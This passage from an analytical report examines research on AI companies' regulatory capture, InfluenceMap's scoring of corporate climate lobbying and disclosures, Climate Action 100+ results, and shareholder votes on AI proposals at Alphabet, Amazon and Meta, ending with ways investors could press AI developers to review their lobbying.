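*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the underlying paper, shows that this description needs correcting. Only 75 of the articles, all from Reuters, came from a systematic search around those events. The researchers drew the other 25 from their own collection, partly because the articles concerned capture. Those 25 averaged 3.2 mechanisms each, compared with 2.3 in the Reuters articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' collection but only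 3% of those from Reuters, so the combined totals depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles.

Two researchers read each article and sorted what they found into 27 mechanisms. Before discussing their answers, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped cases where they couldn't agree. This is a reasonable way to develop categories, but the initial disagreement suggests that another team might produce different counts.

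The study also doesn't separate lobbying for stronger rules from lobbying for weaker ones. Its definition of lobbying covers any communication meant to influence decisions or create favorable positions, so a letter asking a governor to sign a safety law would count. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they state that their study doesn't measure how much of it occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. The study is better evidence of the kinds of influence journalists report than of how far companies control AI policy.

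*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. It examined 2,664 public comments submitted to US federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. If the theory were right, companies' comments should have cited more technical material than others did. Instead, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper concludes that public comments alone offer little support for the theory. This result doesn't cover private meetings, and a comment with few citations may still be influential.

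### What a lobbying score can record

None of these studies provides a way to infer a company's motive from its position, and neither does a lobbying score. Three developers that support an audit law could all earn +2 on InfluenceMap's scale, even if one fears a catastrophe, another wants to burden a rival, and the third expects the law to pass anyway. A company that opposes the law could earn −2 whether it wants no regulation or thinks the audits would fail.

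Without guessing at motives, an index could record beside each score whether the company proposed an alternative, whether that alternative had a realistic chance of adoption, how the company responded to amendments, and who would bear the cost of the rule. These entries should stay separate from the score because the same fact can have opposite meanings. For example, a low compliance cost might make a developer's support for a law seem less sincere, but the cost may be low because the developer kept its pledge and adopted strong safeguards years ago.

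The score also depends on the assumption that the rule is worth supporting. An analyst who treated every bill with safety duties as a step forward would have given OpenAI +2 for backing Illinois's SB 3444 and Anthropic −2 for opposing it, despite the bill's liability shield. The analyst has to judge what a bill would do before scoring support or opposition.

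## Disclosure and investor pressure to align lobbying with pledges

Investors are among the main users of InfluenceMap's climate scores. InfluenceMap has worked with them since 2017 to check what companies report about their own lobbying. Since 2022, Climate Action 100+, the investor coalition that presses the world's largest corporate emitters to act on climate change, has also used InfluenceMap's results in its benchmark. Many of those emitters now publish reviews of their lobbying, and somewhat fewer lobby against climate policy than in 2023. Investors don't appear to have put similar pressure on AI developers.

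### The Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying

In March 2022 a group of investors launched the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, which sets out what they expect from companies that try to influence climate policy. The Church of England Pensions Board, the Swedish pension fund AP7 and BNP Paribas Asset Management developed it. InfluenceMap supported the work, according to the Church of England's *New global standard on responsible climate lobbying*, and now assesses companies against the standard it helped to write.

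The investor networks behind the standard had more than 3,800 members and signatories, who managed over $130 trillion. Reuters' *Investors launch global standard for corporate climate lobbying* (2022) attributed the standard's position to investors managing that whole sum. This probably overstates their support, because an investor can belong to a network without endorsing everything it publishes.

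The standard has 14 indicators, which the Embedding Project groups into commitments, governance and actions. Under the standard, a company should have a process for checking every year that its lobbying fits the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and a plan for dealing with associations that lobby against that goal. It should also report the conflicts it finds and what it did about them. The UN's expert group on net-zero pledges made similar recommendations eight months later.

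Dawson's *Global standard on responsible climate lobbying launches* describes a standard under which companies either follow each indicator or explain why they don't. A company that does neither breaks no law, but Reuters reported that it could face a shareholder vote. Investors were already using this threat. They filed a record 46 resolutions on climate lobbying for the 2022 season of annual meetings, according to ESG Today's *Investor Group Launches Standard to Assess and Guide Corporate Climate Lobbying*. Investors often withdraw a resolution when the company agrees to their request, so the number filed shows how much they cared about lobbying but not how often they won.

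### Three ratings for each company

InfluenceMap rates each Climate Action 100+ company on its actual lobbying, the accuracy of its disclosures, and how well it reviews its lobbying for conflicts with the 1.5°C goal.

The rating for actual lobbying uses the letter grade that combines the Organization Score with the Relationship Score for trade associations. A company meets the criteria with a B or better, partly meets them with a grade from B− to D+, and fails with a D or lower.

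To rate accuracy, analysts compare the company's published account with the evidence in LobbyMap. According to InfluenceMap, a company gets full credit for reporting its own lobbying if it leaves out no more than one important item. An item is important if it shows repeated engagement on a specific policy, or a single significant act such as direct contact with policymakers. A carmaker that reported its support for charging stations but left out two letters asking a ministry to weaken an emissions standard would get partial credit. A company that publishes only general statements, such as support for the Paris Agreement, gets none. Analysts apply a similar test to what the company reports about its associations.

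A company can pass this test without disclosing everything, because analysts can check its account only against lobbying they know about. If nobody outside the company has heard of a private meeting, the company can leave it out and still pass.

### What a lobbying review contains

In a lobbying review, a company lists the policy positions that it and its associations have taken, judges whether each one fits its climate goals, and explains what it will do about those that don't. InfluenceMap's *Assessment of Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Disclosures* (2024) sets out seven criteria for rating these reviews. A review earns two points for each criterion it meets and one for each it partly meets.

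| Criterion | What earns two points |
|---|---|
| Regular monitoring | The company publishes a review every year or commits to doing so |
| Method | It explains its criteria and each judgment, and uses 1.5°C as the standard |
| Plan for conflicts | It lists the steps it will take and when it will take them |
| Finding conflicts in its own lobbying | It identifies every case in InfluenceMap's database |
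| Acting on them | It shows that it has acted on every case |
| Finding conflicts in its associations' lobbying | It identifies every case in InfluenceMap's database |
| Acting on them | It shows that it has acted on every case |

The steps in a company's plan might include criticizing an association in public, withholding money from it, or ending its membership.

Suppose a company publishes a review every year (2 points) but doesn't use 1.5°C as its standard (1) or explain when it would leave an association (1). It overlooks two of its own hostile letters (1) and does nothing about its own lobbying (0). It also misses two partly misaligned associations (1) and takes some action on others (1). It scores 7 out of 14 points, or 50%.

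A review partly meets the criteria at 25% and meets them at 75%, which takes 11 of the 14 points. A company that had an excellent process and admitted every conflict, but acted on none of them, would get 10 points, or 71%, so the top rating requires at least some action.

InfluenceMap's scoring favors companies that already support climate policy. If InfluenceMap has no important evidence of a company lobbying against climate policy, the company automatically gets all four points for finding and acting on conflicts in its own lobbying. Those points are 29% of the total, enough for a partial rating if the company publishes any review at all. In a press release, InfluenceMap observed that progress on reporting came mainly from companies that already lobbied for policies in line with the science. That may be true, but the scoring rules alone would produce some of this pattern.

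Checking companies' disclosures against InfluenceMap's database prevents a company from clearing itself by choosing easy criteria. However, a company can also lose points over an honest disagreement. If a steelmaker thinks its opposition to a carbon tax is compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C and explains why, analysts who disagree will still count the opposition as an unreported conflict.

InfluenceMap ignores disclosures more than two years old. A company can't publish one good review and rely on it indefinitely.

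### What the ratings show

Climate Action 100+'s *Net Zero Company Benchmark 2025 Results* (2025) covers 164 companies.

| | Meets criteria | Partly meets them | Doesn't meet them | No review published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual lobbying | 2% | 74% | 23% | does not apply |
| Accuracy of disclosure | 1% | 54% | 45% | does not apply |
| Review of conflicts | 2% | 24% | 13% | 61% |

About 64 companies, or 39%, had published a review. The share was 69% in Europe, which implies about a quarter elsewhere. Only four reviews scored above 75%, all from European companies. The first two companies to reach that level had done so the year before.

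These results also give a rough update of InfluenceMap's 2023 comparison of pledges and lobbying. About 80% of the companies had a long-term target for cutting emissions, but only 2% had lobbying that broadly supported the Paris goals, and another 1% had too little evidence for a grade. So at least 77% had both a target and lobbying that fell short. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2023 one because the Climate Action 100+ list consists of very large emitters.

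Lobbying improved in 2024 and then stalled. The share of companies that failed the rating for actual lobbying fell from 29% in 2023 to 23% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. The share that met the criteria was 4% in 2023 and 2024, then fell to 2% in 2025. That drop represents only about three companies and resulted from their associations' lobbying.

InfluenceMap's *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) credits investor pressure for the improvement in 2024 and attributes most of that improvement to better scores for the companies' associations. But a company can also raise its Relationship Score by publicly disagreeing with an association, and a record 69 companies reported that year on how they handled conflicts with theirs. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect more public disagreement rather than better lobbying.

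The effect of investors is also hard to separate from other influences. InfluenceMap found a larger improvement between 2019 and 2025 among nearly 200 big European companies, at least two-thirds of which weren't on the Climate Action 100+ list. Changes in European policy or markets could have caused the improvement in both groups. A better test would compare companies on the list with similar companies just below its cut-off.

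### Changing an association or leaving it

Unilever, the consumer goods company, is Climate Action 100+'s best example of a company that changed its approach. Investors raised lobbying with Unilever in 2023, and in March 2024 it published a review of 27 associations. The coalition's *Progress Update 2025* (2026) reports that the number of associations with no conflict rose from 13 to 18 within about a year, and that several moved away from obstructing climate policy.

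This is better evidence than a promise to review memberships, because the associations' positions appear to have changed. It doesn't show how much of the change Unilever caused, since other members may have pushed for the same thing. Unilever was also unusually willing. In May 2025 it had the highest score in InfluenceMap's assessment of climate lobbying. North American oil and gas companies had the worst scores in the 2024 benchmark.

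The strongest step a company can take is to leave an association, as Total did with the American Petroleum Institute in 2021. The company's dues then no longer fund lobbying it opposes. But its exit also removes a dissenting member, which may make it easier for the remaining members to agree on a hostile position. A review can reveal a conflict without resolving it, as when Shell stayed in the institute after its own reviews had found one.

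### After the largest investors left

In February 2024, JPMorgan Asset Management, State Street Global Advisors and PIMCO withdrew from Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock transferred its membership to its international arm (Climate Action 100+, 2024). Jessop and Kerber reported in *JPMorgan, State Street quit climate group, BlackRock steps back* that the departures followed a request for members to take stronger action.

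State Street told S&P Global that the new requirements didn't fit its independent approach to voting and dealing with companies. Political pressure may have mattered too. Two months earlier, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed State Street and BlackRock for documents about what it called "collusive agreements" to promote left-wing goals. The coalition's latest progress report opens with a long disclaimer that members make their own decisions and must not coordinate their votes.

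The coalition had more than 700 members at the time, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan, State Street leave biggest climate investor group*. At the end of 2025 it had more than 600. The managers that left still own shares and can vote them, but companies have less reason to expect them to push for a lobbying review.

The ratings don't show a clear effect of the investors' departures. They improved in the round that closed in August 2024, six months after the departures, and stalled a year later. Because LobbyMap counts evidence for up to five years, changes in companies' behavior would affect their scores only gradually. Disclosure can change faster. InfluenceMap's Ciara Ellis said in a comment that Climate Action 100+ (2025) published with the latest results that the quality of lobbying disclosures in North America had fallen by over 20% that year. She noted that the politics around climate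 had changed, which could explain both the weaker disclosures and the departures.

### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of listed technology companies have voted on many AI proposals, though apparently none about lobbying on AI rules. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) covers Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, where the number of AI proposals reached double digits for the first time. Average support was 7.6%, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024. The proposals have varied from year to year, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean investors care less about AI.

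The AI proposal with the most support in 2026 asked Amazon how data centers and AI would affect its climate targets. It got 18.4% of the vote. At Microsoft, a December 2023 proposal on AI misinformation got 21%, according to Fortune (2024). *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) lists all ten of the company's shareholder proposals that year, and none concerned lobbying.

The closest precedent is a 2025 shareholder proposal about Alphabet's lobbying on child safety. TechGraph reported 655 million votes for it and 11.8 billion against, or about 5% support.

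A low vote doesn't always mean that a proposal had no effect. One of the 2026 proposals asked Alphabet to make its audit committee responsible for overseeing AI, and it got less than 4% of the vote. Alphabet had created a separate risk and compliance committee the previous October and cited it as a reason to reject the proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts this as a proposal influencing the company, but the timing doesn't show that Alphabet created the committee because of the proposal.

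Companies may also find it easier to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. The US Securities and Exchange Commission used to review companies' requests to exclude proposals, but it stopped for the 2026 proxy season. Four of the 12 proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, compared with none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026.

### How founders' shares limit a vote

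At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calculates that these shares are 6.9% of Alphabet's total but carry 58.9% of the votes. Some other shareholders didn't vote, so if every Class B share was voted, those shares supplied about 68% of the votes counted in 2026. If their holders all sided with the board, a proposal that won every other vote would still get only about 32%.

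Shareholders asked Alphabet to give every share one vote, and the proposal got 31%. Removing the Class B votes raises that to an estimated 96%. The same calculation for a proposal on the data Alphabet uses to train AI is:

Total votes without Class B = 12,370 million − 8,358 million = 4,012 million

Support without Class B = 1,511 million / 4,012 million ≈ 38%

The child-safety lobbying proposal officially received 12% support. The article calls its method conservative, but the method gives the highest possible estimate of outside support because it assumes that every Class B share was voted and none backed the proposal. If some weren't voted, more of the opposition came from outside shareholders. With the 2026 share count as an approximation, support among outside shareholders was at most about 16%, so the proposal would have failed even without the founders' votes.

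Meta's founder has slightly stronger control, with 60.8% of the votes. A proposal to end the two-class share system got 26.5% of the vote in 2026, and Glass Lewis found that most other shareholders supported it. The proposal's backers, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, put outside support at 88% the year before.

A defeated proposal can still embarrass a board, especially if most outside investors supported it. But when a company's founders control the vote, the board can't lose, so it has less reason to settle with investors beforehand. Amazon's founder doesn't control the vote, so a vote there is a better test of whether investors want a review of AI lobbying.

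### What investors could ask of AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic aren't listed, so outsiders can't buy a few shares and put a proposal on the ballot. Both companies were reportedly considering stock market listings in early 2026. A US listing would let outside shareholders propose a lobbying review, but if founders or other insiders kept a majority of the votes, as at Alphabet and Meta, they could vote it down. A listing also wouldn't by itself require a company to publish its position on every AI bill.

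The EU AI Act, its code of practice and California's SB 53 don't require developers to report their lobbying, and US federal lobbying reports don't include the positions companies take.

The Global Standard appears to have no AI equivalent, and parts of it would be hard to copy. Reviews under it compare lobbying with the 1.5°C goal, and governments have not agreed on a similar goal for AI. The accuracy test would be much easier to adapt because it requires only a record of what a company and its associations asked for, without a judgment about which policy is best.

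Google, for example, could use its review to list TechNet's and CCIA's opposition to state safety bills and say whether it agreed. OpenAI would have to mention its August 2025 letter to Newsom alongside its later claim to have supported SB 53. Under InfluenceMap's rules, OpenAI could omit that one letter and still get full credit. An AI version of the rules should be stricter, because there are far fewer AI bills and a single letter can be most of a company's record on one of them.

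The investors who could ask for such reviews may also want different things. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy has a reason to worry about damage one company could do to the rest, while a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI may care more about growth. Pressure from an investor such as Andreessen Horowitz, which helped fund Leading the Future, could widen the gap between a developer's pledges and its lobbying.

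For now, employees may have more influence than outside shareholders at the private AI developers. Staff appeals didn't save SB 1047, but the Brockmans dropped their second donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. Those employees had no formal vote on the decision, but OpenAI depends on people who could work for its rivals.
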